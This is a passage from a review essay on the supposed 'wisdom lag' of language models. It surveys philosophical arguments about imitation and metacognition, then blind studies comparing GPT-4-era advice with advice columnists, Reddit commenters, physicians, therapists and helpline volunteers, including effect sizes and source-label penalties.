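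Bentham's Bulldog offers an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproduction, not philosophy, yet left them able to discover some philosophical truths. General intelligence might bring philosophical competence to AI in the same way, though Bentham's Bulldog thinks it could go either way. The essay also presents a plan from Carl Shulman for questions whose answers nobody can check. Developers would train several very capable AIs to reason by different methods, for instance giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would see which did best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those AIs the uncheckable questions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes a point close to the wrong-test argument, that the best method for one kind of question may not be the best for the other, especially if good moral reasoning needs the right intuitions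 to start from.

Lazar's position lies between the two camps. He regards competence on single written cases as "either solved or solvable", but he points out that anyone who has summarized a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. *Discerning What Matters*, which he co-wrote, also criticizes existing tests for relying on such prepackaged scenarios. The husband did this work for GPT-4 when he decided what to put in his letter. Dai worries about problems that nobody has described for the model in this way. His interview with Forethought covered "illegible problems", crucial issues that almost nobody has noticed.

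Lazar thinks the main remaining challenge is coherence, where an agent's judgments on different cases make sense together. An incoherent agent's behavior in unfamiliar situations is unpredictable, even if each of its past answers was reasonable. His group found that models' preferences were less coherent on topics further from their alignment training, which gives the wrong-test argument some empirical support.

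### Missing metacognition

Johnson and colleagues suggest why skill with familiar dilemmas might not carry over to unfamiliar ones. They consider "perspectival" metacognition central to wisdom. It includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, seeking other viewpoints, balancing conflicting interests and noticing whether a case resembles earlier ones. They distinguish it from checking one's memory or arithmetic, where there is a clear standard of accuracy. An advisor with good rules of thumb can manage a familiar problem without much of it. In an unfamiliar case, the advisor has to notice that the rules no longer fit, and one who cannot will still sound just as sure.

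They accept that models have some metacognition. Models can monitor and control some of their own internal activity, sort mathematics problems by the procedure needed to solve them, and judge on easier problems whether a step led in the right direction. But models often invent an answer instead of admitting they don't know, and they have trouble assessing their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

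Johnson and colleagues think ordinary training is part of the cause. It rewards a model's output and not its reasoning, so a judge may approve an answer that the model reached by reasoning poorly. A system trained this way could make many of the same decisions as a wise person without being wise. This is the imitation argument with an added prediction that imitation should fail when an advisor has to recognise that the usual answer is wrong.

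Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the much stronger claim that models "lack metacognition entirely" and that a phrase such as "I'm not sure" is only a string of words. The abilities that Johnson and colleagues list count against this. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that humans can refrain from judging while a model must always produce something. A model must produce words, but it can use them to decline to give a verdict or to ask what the letter left out.

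The weaker claim is better supported, although part of the case for it is dated. Johnson and colleagues suggest that models may struggle because they generate one word at a time, without explicit planning or feedback from later processing to earlier. Reasoning models now get a kind of feedback from their own discarded attempts. But developers trained them partly on problems with checkable answers, so this feedback may have improved the metacognition needed for proofs much more than the kind needed to consider other perspectives.

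### What would refute each argument

May's version of the imitation argument is testable. If models only imitate, their advice should get worse on unseen cases, their verdicts should shift with irrelevant details, and people who follow the advice should do no better than people who don't. If none of this happened across a wide range of cases, it would be hard to say what "only" meant in the claim that models only imitate.

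Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that "Epistemia does not depend on error rates" and that it persists even when a model's answers are accurate and well calibrated. No record of good advice could therefore count against their view. They may still be right about readers, since a person who accepts correct answers without evaluating them does give something up. But their claim cannot support a wisdom lag, because it applies to mathematics and code as much as to advice. It would make the models' technical skill an imitation too, leaving no gap between technical skill and wisdom.

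Requiring advisors to show the right reasoning carries a milder version of this risk. Johnson and colleagues propose starting from tasks that measure wise reasoning in people, and they recommend changing the content of any published task so that models cannot recall it. Experts could then score the reasoning as well as the answer. But a model's account of its reasoning may be a story it produces afterwards. Johnson and colleagues point out that, on one theory of the mind, people's accounts of their own reasons are also stories. If that is right, Appiah might also fail a test that required advisors to report faithfully how they reached their advice.

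The wrong-test argument could also become unfalsifiable because it concerns questions that give no feedback. A critic can always say that nobody has tested the relevant skill, and could reclassify any area where models do well as familiar territory. Critics could avoid this by saying in advance which results would change their minds. Two possible tests are forecasts of unprecedented events, which eventually prove right or wrong, and answers to newly invented puzzles, which philosophers could grade without knowing who wrote them. Neither test would settle whether AI can be trusted with the long-run future, but strong results on both would make a wide lag less likely.

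The wrong-test argument also establishes less than its defenders sometimes want. If models would win the ratings whether or not they lagged on philosophy and strategy, then by Bayes' rule a win is not evidence for or against the lag. The case for a lag has to come from somewhere else, such as Dai's reasons for thinking that philosophy is hard to learn and hard to check.

### The cruxes

Defenders and critics of the models disagree mainly on these points:

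1. **Whether readers can tell sound advice from advice that is only well worded.** The better they are at it, the less often imitation alone would win, and the more a win is worth.
2. **Whether models give good advice on cases unlike their training text.** Cases designed to mislead them would be the most informative.
3. **Whether a model's verdict follows the morally relevant facts.** It should change when those facts change, and stay the same when only the wording does.
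4. **Whether models recognise when they are out of their depth.** Johnson and colleagues think this is the weak link, while the evidence they cite shows some ability on well-defined problems.
5. **Whether people who take the advice fare better.** Neither persuasiveness nor a cultural average guarantees it.
6. **Whether skill with everyday dilemmas carries over to strategy and philosophy.** Carlsmith expects the ability to arrive eventually by default, and Dai thinks the uncertainty is too great to rely on that.
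7. **Whether the process matters when the results are good.** Experiments cannot settle this, because it depends on what people mean by wisdom.

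## Blind comparisons with advice columnists and ordinary advisors

Six research teams have shown people advice or moral explanations from a model and from humans without revealing which was which. On average, the model did as well as or better than the humans in all six sets of experiments. The margins range from a barely statistically significant preference for the model to nearly three in four readers preferring it, and they depend heavily on how each team designed the comparison.

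Most of the models in these comparisons are old. OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-4o in 2024, and GPT-5, the newest of the group, in 2025. Current models may do better or worse compared with people.

### The Ethicist letters

The often-repeated 60 percent comes from the first of two stages in Meincke and colleagues' study, in the autumn of 2023. They showed the 20 letters to three panels. They paid 100 people from Prolific $15 each, and 69 MBA students at the Wharton School volunteered outside class. They also invited 18 experts (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics) and offered each a $250 gift card, and 17 answered. They excluded any answer that took less than 20 seconds.

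In the forced choice, the online raters picked GPT-4's reply 59.6 percent of the time, the experts 55.5 percent and the MBA students 51.3 percent. Only the online raters' result is clearly different from an even split, and the expert panel made too few choices for a conclusive result. On the seven-point scale, the students gave the lowest ratings, 4.27 for Appiah and 4.21 for GPT-4, while the other panels gave both about 5.

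The 2023 working paper by Terwiesch and Meincke reports the same result with different numbers: 60.15 percent for the online raters (311 of 517 choices), 90 MBA students instead of 69, and 12 experts in the forced choice instead of 11.

The team preregistered the second stage and ran it in 2025 with 642 online participants, each of whom saw five of the same 20 letters. One group read only the letters and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. Another group read both replies labelled with their true sources, and a third read them without labels.

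The third group repeated the original blind test with about four times as many online raters, who chose GPT-4's reply only 53.7 percent of the time. The effect size was about d = 0.13, down from 0.34 in the first stage. With 1,060 choices the margin of error would be roughly three percentage points, but it is somewhat larger because each rater made five choices. The true preference for GPT-4 could be close to zero, so the 60 percent from 2023 was probably too high.

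An average near 50 percent could mean that the two replies were about equally good every time, or that each side won on different letters. The statistical model that Meincke and colleagues fitted points to the second. It works in log-odds, where a log-odds of x corresponds to a probability of

p = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

In the unlabelled group, the log-odds of choosing GPT-4 averaged 0.169, with a standard deviation of 0.617 across letters. A typical reader would choose GPT-4 with probability 0.69 for a letter one standard deviation above the average (log-odds 0.786) and 0.39 for a letter one standard deviation below it (log-odds −0.448). If the log-odds are normally distributed across letters, GPT-4 would be the favourite on about 60 percent of letters and Appiah on the rest. The overall score is less useful for judging the model than knowing which letters favoured it.

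In the study by Meincke and colleagues, people who read both labelled replies generally chose the AI more often than people who had seen no advice, but on four letters they chose it less often. These letters tended to be less emotional. One asked about moving unattended belongings on a beach, and another about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's reply was more abstract. This is weak evidence, because there were only four letters and the team looked for patterns in them only after seeing the results. If the pattern held up, GPT-4 would be better at consoling people and laying out considerations than at reaching a decision, which is a large part of practical judgment.

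### Ten columns and fifty questions

Howe and colleagues tested GPT-4 against a wider range of columnists. They drew five questions at random from each of ten advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners, Ask a Manager and The Ethicist. They pasted each question into a fresh chat with the words "Please respond to the following question", took the first answer, and removed phrases that would reveal its source, such as "I am a chatbot". Unlike the Ethicist team, they gave GPT-4 no sample to imitate and no instruction to be kind.

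Each of 402 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read one question with answers from GPT-4 and a columnist, and chose which answer was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better. Raters clearly preferred GPT-4's answers on all five measures. Those answers were also about twice as long, averaging 281 words against the columnists' 142, so length could have explained the preference. For a second survey with 400 new raters, the team told GPT-4 to keep each answer shorter than the columnist's. Its answers then averaged 143 words, and raters again preferred them on all five.

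Howe and colleagues published these results as a chart and a set of test statistics, but the statistics allow a reader to recover the percentages in the second survey. If a share p of n raters chooses GPT-4, the test of whether p differs from one half gives

t = (p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p)/(n − 1))

For "better", t was 10.2 and n was 400, which gives a proportion of about 73 percent. The same calculation gives 77 percent for "more complete" and 69 percent for "more empathetic". The method seems sound because it also reproduces a figure the team did report, the 85 percent of raters who said they would want a human to answer a question of their own.

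A 73 percent preference converts to roughly d = 0.85, several times GPT-4's margin over Appiah. The difference in opponents probably explains part of the gap. Appiah writes around 340 words per letter, and the Ethicist team had told GPT-4 to write like him. Many of the other columnists answer in a paragraph or two, and some, such as Miss Manners, are popular for their wit. Cutting GPT-4's answers to the same length removed its advantage in words, but the columnists were still writing for thousands of readers as well as for the person who asked.

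In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues returned to The Ethicist with a newer model, GPT-4o, and a larger set of 50 letters and 900 raters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. There was no significant difference in nuance, arguably the quality of the five closest to practical judgment. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead.

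### Ordinary people as the benchmark

Most people with a problem ask a friend or a forum rather than a columnist, so comparisons with ordinary advisors are closer to the choice they face. In their first study, Dillion and colleagues had 501 American adults rate explanations of moral judgments written by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants. The raters found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, but The Decoder describes the differences as small.

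In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong, and picked the best answer for each act. GPT-4 answered the same question once per act. Then 286 American adults compared the ten pairs of answers on ten qualities, believing that people had written all of them. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and agreed with them more often. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

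The team reports a large effect, r = −0.64, where the minus sign means that raters favoured GPT-4. This measures how consistently raters leaned towards GPT-4, not how large their preference was. Scores for each quality could run from −10, if a rater preferred GPT-4 on every pair, to +10, if they always preferred the student. The average score for agreement was −2.1, which would be about a six-to-four split in favour of GPT-4 if every rater had stated a preference every time.

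The task also called for little practical judgment, because the raters were comparing explanations of verdicts that were mostly easy to reach. Five of the acts were plainly wrong, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint for drug money. The other five only broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4's lead was larger on the serious wrongs, even though few people would need advice about an act like the robbery.

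GPT-4 did not pass as human in the other half of the test. Once Aharoni and colleagues revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 percent of participants identified it more often than not. When asked how the answers differed, 70 percent mentioned word choice and 70 percent mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, while the students' answers averaged 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's high ratings to its style.

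Earlier models did less well. *A moral Turing test* (2026) describes experiments, some with two early GPT-3.5 models, in which participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices. Participants could tell whether a person or a model had written a justification more often than chance, but less than 75 percent of the time. Their agreement ratings showed no overall preference for either source.

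Osborne and Bailey's *Me vs. the machine?* is closer to real advice but uses only one question, which asks for a few sentences of advice to a friend who finds it hard to be authentic while dating. The researchers collected answers from 95 online workers and one from ChatGPT. Then 168 people each rated ChatGPT's answer and one randomly chosen human answer without knowing the source of either. ChatGPT scored higher on quality (d = 0.54), effectiveness (d = 0.37) and authenticity (d = 0.22). Supplementary studies with Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern.

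ChatGPT's answer began, "Authenticity in dating starts with self-awareness and self-acceptance." This is hard to object to, but it seems unlikely to change what anyone does on a date. The question described no one in particular, though, so ChatGPT had nothing to tailor its advice to. The study used many raters but only one piece of ChatGPT's advice, so it cannot show how often ChatGPT would win on other questions. Some of the online workers who supplied the human advice may also have used a chatbot. The example that Osborne and Bailey print from one worker recommends "genuine communication", says that it is "essential to embrace vulnerability", and reads much like chatbot writing. If some workers did use one, the study understates the gap between ChatGPT and people writing unaided.

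Kumar and colleagues compared the models with stronger amateur advice, which users of the self-discipline forum had already voted up. They began with the forum's 1,000 most popular requests for advice between April 2022 and April 2024, removed distressing or unusable ones, and sampled 50 of the remaining 300. For each request they took the comment with the most votes and one at the 90th percentile. Each of the 161 raters scored four unlabelled replies to each of two posts. The raters preferred both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to both comments. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o only in seeming slightly less eager to please.

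A second experiment helps to explain what the raters valued. The team took 25 of the posts and had a model edit the top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's reply in two ways, once by finding and filling gaps itself and once by following suggestions from the first group of raters. A new group of 49 raters ranked the four edited replies. They ranked the Reddit comment edited without suggestions first for overall effectiveness, ahead of both versions of GPT-4o's reply, but ranked GPT-4o's reply edited without suggestions first for long-term benefit.

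The edited human comment kept a stranger's central message, which suggests that the basic recommendation was sound and that raters had marked the original down for what it left out. The edited comment was also longer, averaging 317 words instead of 113, although the instructions asked for minimal changes. The human comment edited with the raters' suggestions stayed at about 120 words and finished last in both rankings. Length alone can't explain the models' success, since GPT-4 beat the columnists at equal length, but here the longer version of the human advice did far better. The rankings don't show whether the extra words made the advice more useful to the person who posted.

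### Reluctance and labels

Before reading any advice, most people say they want it from a human. In the 2025 Ethicist experiment, the group that saw no advice chose the human expert 72.6 percent of the time. Osborne and Bailey asked people to rate their preference on ten topics from 0 (AI advice) to 100 (human advice), and the average was 63. The preference for human advice was strongest for relationships, at 81. Technology and software was the only topic on which people leaned towards AI, at 46.

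In the study by Meincke and colleagues, the share of people choosing the human fell from 72.6 percent among those who had not read the advice to 53.2 percent among those who read both replies with their sources labelled, and to 46.3 percent among those who read them without labels. They interpret the first drop as reluctance fading once people see how good the AI's advice is. They concede, though, that the wording of the question also changed. The first group said whom they would rather hear from, while the other two said which reply was more useful, and a person can find a chatbot's reply more useful and still want to hear from a human. A programming error also kept the planned attention checks from running, which probably added noise.

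The comparison between the labelled and unlabelled groups is cleaner, because both read the same texts and answered the same question. The label lowered GPT-4's result by about seven percentage points (roughly d = 0.25). In Osborne and Bailey's label experiment, with 527 participants and a single text, the ChatGPT label lowered ratings of effectiveness (d = 0.45), quality (d = 0.30) and authenticity (d = 0.59). People who knew the source were also less willing to recommend the advice (d = 0.33).

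Labels also affected how people compared the advice with their own. Participants who knew that ChatGPT had written the advice rated it about as good as advice they had just written. Those who thought another worker had written it rated it above their own, by d = 0.47 on quality. However, *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports that the AI label lowered ratings of the supposed author but not of the advice.

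Psychologists call this penalty algorithm aversion, but it may not be a mistake. Knowing who gave the advice helps a reader judge things that can't be checked in 300 words, such as whether the advisor tends to leave out awkward considerations. Appiah has a long public record, while most readers in 2025 had little basis for judging how a chatbot's advice turned out. Discounting the chatbot's advice somewhat would therefore be reasonable, though the experiments can't show whether people discounted it by the right amount.

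The penalty also affects how to interpret the blind results, because the blinding was imperfect in several studies. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, raters flagged the models' replies as AI-written far more often than the human comments, though they also flagged about one human comment in five. Dillion's participants often spotted the AI too. Guesses were no better than chance only in Howe's surveys, at 54 and 49 percent. If raters give lower scores to replies they suspect are AI-written, as the label experiments suggest, then the imperfect blinding reduced the models' margins.

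### Published answers in the training data

Language models learn from internet text, including advice columns, so a model's training data might include the columnist's answers to the test letters. The 20 Ethicist letters were too recent for that, but Terwiesch told Scientific American that GPT-4 had been trained on many of Appiah's earlier columns, so it had probably picked up his habits.

In the other studies, the test questions were more likely to overlap with the models' training data. Howe's questions date from November 2019 to June 2023, and GPT-4's data ended in September 2021. If the questions were spread evenly, the model could have seen about half of them, along with the published replies. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training period also partly overlaps with the letters that Dillion used. The overlap may be larger for the Reddit posts, since GPT-4o's data ran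 to October 2023. Kumar and colleagues checked whether overlap explained their result by testing 20 posts from November 2025. GPT-4o again beat the top comment on every scale, but the raters were three of the paper's authors.

A model that only recalled the columnist's reply would tie with the columnist, but the models mostly won. Overlap with the training data could still have helped them win if they combined that reply with readers' published reactions, which the columnist did not have when writing it. The win was narrowest in the test with the cleanest separation from training data, as one would expect if overlap helped. But that test also had the strongest human opponent and a model instructed to imitate him, so the narrow win may have nothing to do with training data.

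### How large the advantage is

| Experiment | Model | Human advice | Blind raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues, 2023 stage | GPT-4 | Appiah, 20 letters | 186 online raters, students and experts | 57% of choices for GPT-4; d = 0.08 on the scale |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2025 stage | GPT-4 | Same letters | 212 online raters | 53.7% for GPT-4 |
| Howe and colleagues, equal length | GPT-4 | Ten columns, 50 questions | 400 online raters | About 73% found GPT-4 better |
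| Dillion and colleagues, second study | GPT-4o | Appiah, 50 letters | 900 online raters | GPT-4o ahead on most qualities, level on nuance |
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Best of 68 students, ten acts | 286 US adults | Raters agreed with GPT-4 on about two more acts in ten |
| Osborne and Bailey | ChatGPT | 95 online workers, one question | 168 online raters | d = 0.22 to 0.54 for ChatGPT |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Top Reddit comments, 50 posts | 161 people in advice-giving jobs | Both models ranked above both comments |

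GPT-4 beat professional columnists by about d = 0.85, while ChatGPT beat anonymous online workers by 0.54 at most. If these margins measured how wise the advisors are, the columnists would seem to give worse advice than the online workers, which few people would believe. Part of the difference comes from the forced choice, which tends to produce larger effects than separate ratings, and part probably comes from what columnists are trying to do. Changing only the supposed author also moved the ratings by about as much as the gap between ChatGPT and the online workers. Margins of this size are too sensitive to the set-up to show how much better a model's judgment is.

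The direction of the results is more reliable. Six teams compared models with several kinds of human advisor, using raters from crowd workers to clergy, and none found that people clearly preferred the human advice when they didn't know the source. For short written advice on everyday problems, strangers judged models from 2023 and 2024 to be at least as good as most alternatives. This weakens any version of the wisdom lag in which models can't produce advice that people find sensible.

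In every test, the advisor wrote one short reply to one short question and could not ask anything back, which is the first thing a good friend or counsellor would do. Appiah could not ask the husband with the trust fund what his family was afraid of, or whether the couple had ever talked about money. This restriction probably hurts a skilled human more than a model, because a model answers from the text it has anyway. The tests may therefore have left out the part of advising where people have the largest advantage, though none of the results show how large it is.

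The people with the problems did not take part in the blind comparisons, and the raters lost nothing if the advice was bad. People seeking help may want different advice from what outside raters prefer. Kumar and colleagues asked 148 undergraduates to imagine messaging a chatbot about a personal problem, and only a minority preferred one designed as a coach, although raters in the blind comparisons had preferred structured, coach-like guidance.

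The comparisons also provide little evidence of how models' advice has changed over time. The Ethicist team told Knowledge at Wharton that they were curious whether repeating the experiments now would change the results, but their 2025 stage reused GPT-4. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are the only two generations that any of the six teams compared directly.

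## Comparisons with clinicians, therapists and crisis responders

Advice columnists need no licence and have no professional standards for what a good column must contain. Physicians and therapists train for years, and colleagues can rate their work against professional standards for a competent reply or session, rather than by taste alone. Clinicians also do much of their work before they advise anyone, by asking questions, listening and choosing a treatment that suits the person. The best-known comparisons leave out this earlier work because a model and a professional each write a single reply to the same text. Raters in these comparisons prefer the model's reply, but newer studies of whole conversations are less favourable to the models.

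### Physicians on a public forum

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly drew 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. Moderators check the volunteers' credentials, and the team used only physicians' answers. The exchanges dated from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the physicians could not have copied from it. In December the team pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Without knowing the source of the replies, three licensed health professionals picked the better reply in each pair and scored both for quality and empathy from 1 to 5.

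The professionals preferred ChatGPT's reply to the physician's in 78.6 percent of 585 evaluations. ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.13 for quality versus 3.26 for the physicians', and 3.65 for empathy versus 2.15. About 27 percent of the physicians' replies scored below "acceptable" for quality, compared with under 3 percent of ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT's replies were also four times as long as the physicians', averaging 211 words against 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physicians' replies above the median length, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4 percent, and for the longest quarter it fell to 62.0 percent. In effect sizes, ChatGPT's lead shrinks from about d = 1.12 for all replies to 0.43 for the longest quarter. That quarter included replies as short as 62 words, so even these physicians wrote less than ChatGPT on average, and the lead might have shrunk further at equal length.

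In one published example, a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs and told the runner to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. ChatGPT listed similar signs in a much longer, gentler reply. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply, which scored lower than the physician's for quality (4.33 to 4.67) but higher for empathy (4.67 to 2.33).

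Another person had found a hard lump and asked whether to go to the emergency department, a walk-in clinic or their own doctor. The physician wrote that it was not an emergency and advised booking the first available appointment. ChatGPT described when each option would be reasonable. The raters gave ChatGPT full marks for quality and the physician 3.33. A third person described bleeding, painful swelling and a bad smell. The physician suggested an infected pilonidal cyst, a common problem near the tailbone. ChatGPT listed six other possible causes, from haemorrhoids to anal cancer, and two of the three raters preferred its reply.

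In the last two cases the physician committed to a view and ChatGPT laid out possibilities, much as GPT-4 had done in the Ethicist letters where it fared worst. Committing to a view is part of practical judgment, but it is good judgment only if the view is right, and nobody examined these patients. The raters did not score accuracy separately. They were co-authors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge could have biased them. Tests with known answers can measure whether a model reaches the right diagnosis.

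### Therapists who knew about the contest

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) told the human experts in *When ELIZA meets therapists* that they would be compared with a machine, which is unusual in such studies. The researchers recruited ten psychologists, two marriage and family therapists and a psychiatrist, and gave each a month to answer nine of 18 short scenes from couple therapy. Each half of the group then voted for the best answers from the other half. GPT-4 wrote several answers to each scene, and the researchers picked the best.

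830 Americans read either the therapist's or GPT-4's answer to each scene. They rated whether it showed understanding and care, suited a therapy setting, would be relevant to people of different backgrounds, and was something a good therapist would say. These items come from the "common factors" theory, which holds that different schools of therapy work because of the same factors, such as empathy and a good relationship between therapist and client. On a combined scale from 5 to 35, GPT-4 scored 27.7 and the therapists 26.1.

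Hatch and colleagues report this difference as d = 1.63, which would mean that GPT-4 is rated higher in about 88 percent of random pairings. The raw gap looks much smaller, at about a third of a point on each seven-point item. In the team's statistical model, predicted ratings have a standard deviation of a little over 3 points, which would make d about 0.5 and GPT-4's share of wins about 64 percent. The published figure seems to be based on a narrower spread than the one between individual ratings.

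GPT-4 had some advantages. Its instructions defined several of the common factors at length and told it to optimise them, though the therapists also knew they would be judged on these factors. Its answers were nearly twice as long. A language-analysis program rated them as more empathic than the therapists' answers (d = 0.75), but most of that difference disappeared (d = 0.25) when the team controlled for length and for the numbers of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. With only 36 texts, this is weak evidence that wording explains much of GPT-4's lead.

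The panel identified the author correctly only slightly more often than chance, but they rated answers higher when they believed a therapist had written them. Answers they credited to a therapist averaged 29.5, compared with 23.8 for those they credited to ChatGPT. That gap is more than three times the one between answers the therapists and ChatGPT actually wrote. Licensed clinicians had shown the same tendency when they rated GPT-4 against a Swedish newspaper's experts.

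### Crisis responders and compassion

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with five volunteers from a Toronto helpline organisation who were trained to support callers in distress. The volunteers wrote replies to ten first-person accounts, five of happy experiences and five of unhappy ones, and GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account. Raters who did not know the source chose GPT-4's reply 74 percent of the time (equivalent to about d = 0.91). On a five-point compassion scale, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the volunteers 3.47 across raters who were and were not told the source. GPT-4's lead was larger for the unhappy accounts.

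The compassion score came from three questions about whether the reply reflected the writer's emotional state, was compassionate, and was impersonal. A reply could get the highest score without giving any advice. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 writes text that strangers find warm, but little evidence about whether it would recognise what a caller needed to do next.

### How fair the human baselines were

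The physicians on Reddit were volunteers answering strangers in their own time, often in two or three sentences. They had no medical records and no history with the patient, and Ayers and colleagues note that physicians may normally draw on an established relationship. The Reddit replies are therefore a poor guide to how well physicians can advise patients in person and with enough time.

The helpline volunteers had trained for telephone calls, but the experiment asked them for a single written reply. In a supplementary comparison, Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that raters thought the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of laypeople recruited online and selected for empathic writing. The researchers suggest that time pressure and severe cases may limit how empathically professionals communicate. Another explanation is that one written reply cannot show what the training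 adds, such as keeping a frightened caller talking or judging how much danger the caller is in. If so, GPT-4 could score higher than the volunteers on this test without having any of their skill.

The couple therapists had the best conditions. They had a month to write, they knew what they were competing against, and a vote selected their best work. But four of the 13 had no background in couple therapy, and none could ask the couple questions. If the true effect size is closer to d = 0.5 than to 1.63, GPT-4's margin was smallest against the humans who had the most time, although the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to time alone.

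The Reddit comparison uses a weak baseline, but it suits some practical decisions fairly well. Someone with a worrying symptom at midnight may have to choose between a chatbot, a stranger's hurried reply and nothing. A wisdom lag, however, concerns how models compare with skilled people, so a test for one should compare models with clinicians who have time and can talk to the patient.

### Felt empathy and the source label

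It is unclear whether panel members marked answers down because they suspected a machine wrote them, or suspected a machine because they disliked the answers. Experiments that assign authorship labels at random can separate these two explanations.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports nine such studies with 6,282 people, using AI-written replies. According to Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, people found the same replies more supportive, emotionally resonant and caring when they believed a human had written them. Nautilus describes one experiment in which about 1,000 people shared a recent emotional experience. The researchers told half to expect a reply from ChatGPT and half to expect one from a person. Those who believed a person had replied reported more positive emotions and fewer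 negative ones. In another experiment, 40 percent of participants were willing to wait up to two years for a human's reply.

The people in the Nautilus account had written about their own lives, so they were closer to real help-seekers than the strangers who rated replies in the earlier studies. The penalty is modest in the one comparison that gives it in standard units. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label lowered ratings of the advice's empathy by d = 0.27 and its reliability by d = 0.28. Saying that a human and an AI had produced the advice together lowered both by about as much. The AI label had no effect on how easy the advice was to understand. The penalty for ethical advice in the Ethicist experiment was about the same size.

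GPT-4 kept its lead over the helpline volunteers when raters knew who had written each reply, but its share of choices fell from 74 to 62 percent. The lead may disappear among people who receive replies to their own messages. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI's replies were better at making people feel heard, but people who received truthfully labelled replies felt equally heard by AI and by humans. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review, reports that people still prefer human empathy even when they sometimes rate AI's more highly or would have to wait for a human.

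These results don't measure a model's judgment, since the text is the same under both labels. They matter for therapy because part of what helps a client may be the belief that another person understands and cares. Arthur Bran Herbener, a psychologist at Aarhus University who studies therapy chatbots, says in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) that one of the field's big open questions is whether a chatbot's positive regard has the same clinical function as a human's.

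### Whole therapy sessions

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Sessions follow a structure and often last an hour. The therapist has to agree on an agenda with the client, find out what is causing the problem, choose a technique, and change the approach if it does not work. *Therapy as an NLP Task (2024)* therefore argues for comparing models with human counsellors over a full session.

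In a small study by Acevedo and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News (2025), an experienced psychiatrist and ChatGPT each held a 45-minute session, based on the same scenario, with a person playing a patient. The psychiatrist used only Zoom's text chat. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees rated the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved. Of these, 43 percent rated the psychiatrist as very skilful, compared with 16 percent for ChatGPT. The psychiatrist also did better on most parts of the rating scale, which according to the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* (2025) include setting an agenda and helping patients learn from evidence in their own lives.

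This ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, the model that had outperformed the physicians on Reddit almost four times out of five. The comparison provides limited evidence because it used one psychiatrist and one transcript from each side, and psychiatry differs from general medicine. Still, the result is what we would expect if short replies don't show the skills that a conversation requires. In an earlier test recounted by Hatch and colleagues, five relationship therapists gave an AI's single session high marks on 12 therapeutic skills, and only two of them guessed that a machine had conducted it. That result points the other way, but the test had no human session for comparison.

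*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Herbener and colleagues, is the largest study of complete sessions. In it, 65 university students with mild or moderate distress, such as presentation anxiety or perfectionism, each had a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. Sessions averaged 49 messages. A second model tracked the time and the conversation and steered the chatbot through building rapport, understanding the problem, applying a technique and closing. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, on which the maximum is 66 points and 40 is considered adequate.

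The chatbot reached the threshold of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with a pooled average of 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies that used the same scale (d ≈ −0.30). By the conversion used for the columnists, the chatbot would outscore a randomly chosen therapist about 42 percent of the time. The human average is only just above the threshold, so many of the human sessions probably fell short too.

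The result depends heavily on which human studies are included. The chatbot scored about the same as therapists in the six studies that Herbener and colleagues judged to be of high quality (d = −0.08), and well above therapists in five studies of medium quality (d = 0.52). Therapists in the remaining studies must therefore have scored far higher than the chatbot. Raters in different studies also seem to use the scale quite differently, and the chatbot's raters knew they were scoring an AI, so the overall comparison with therapists is rough.

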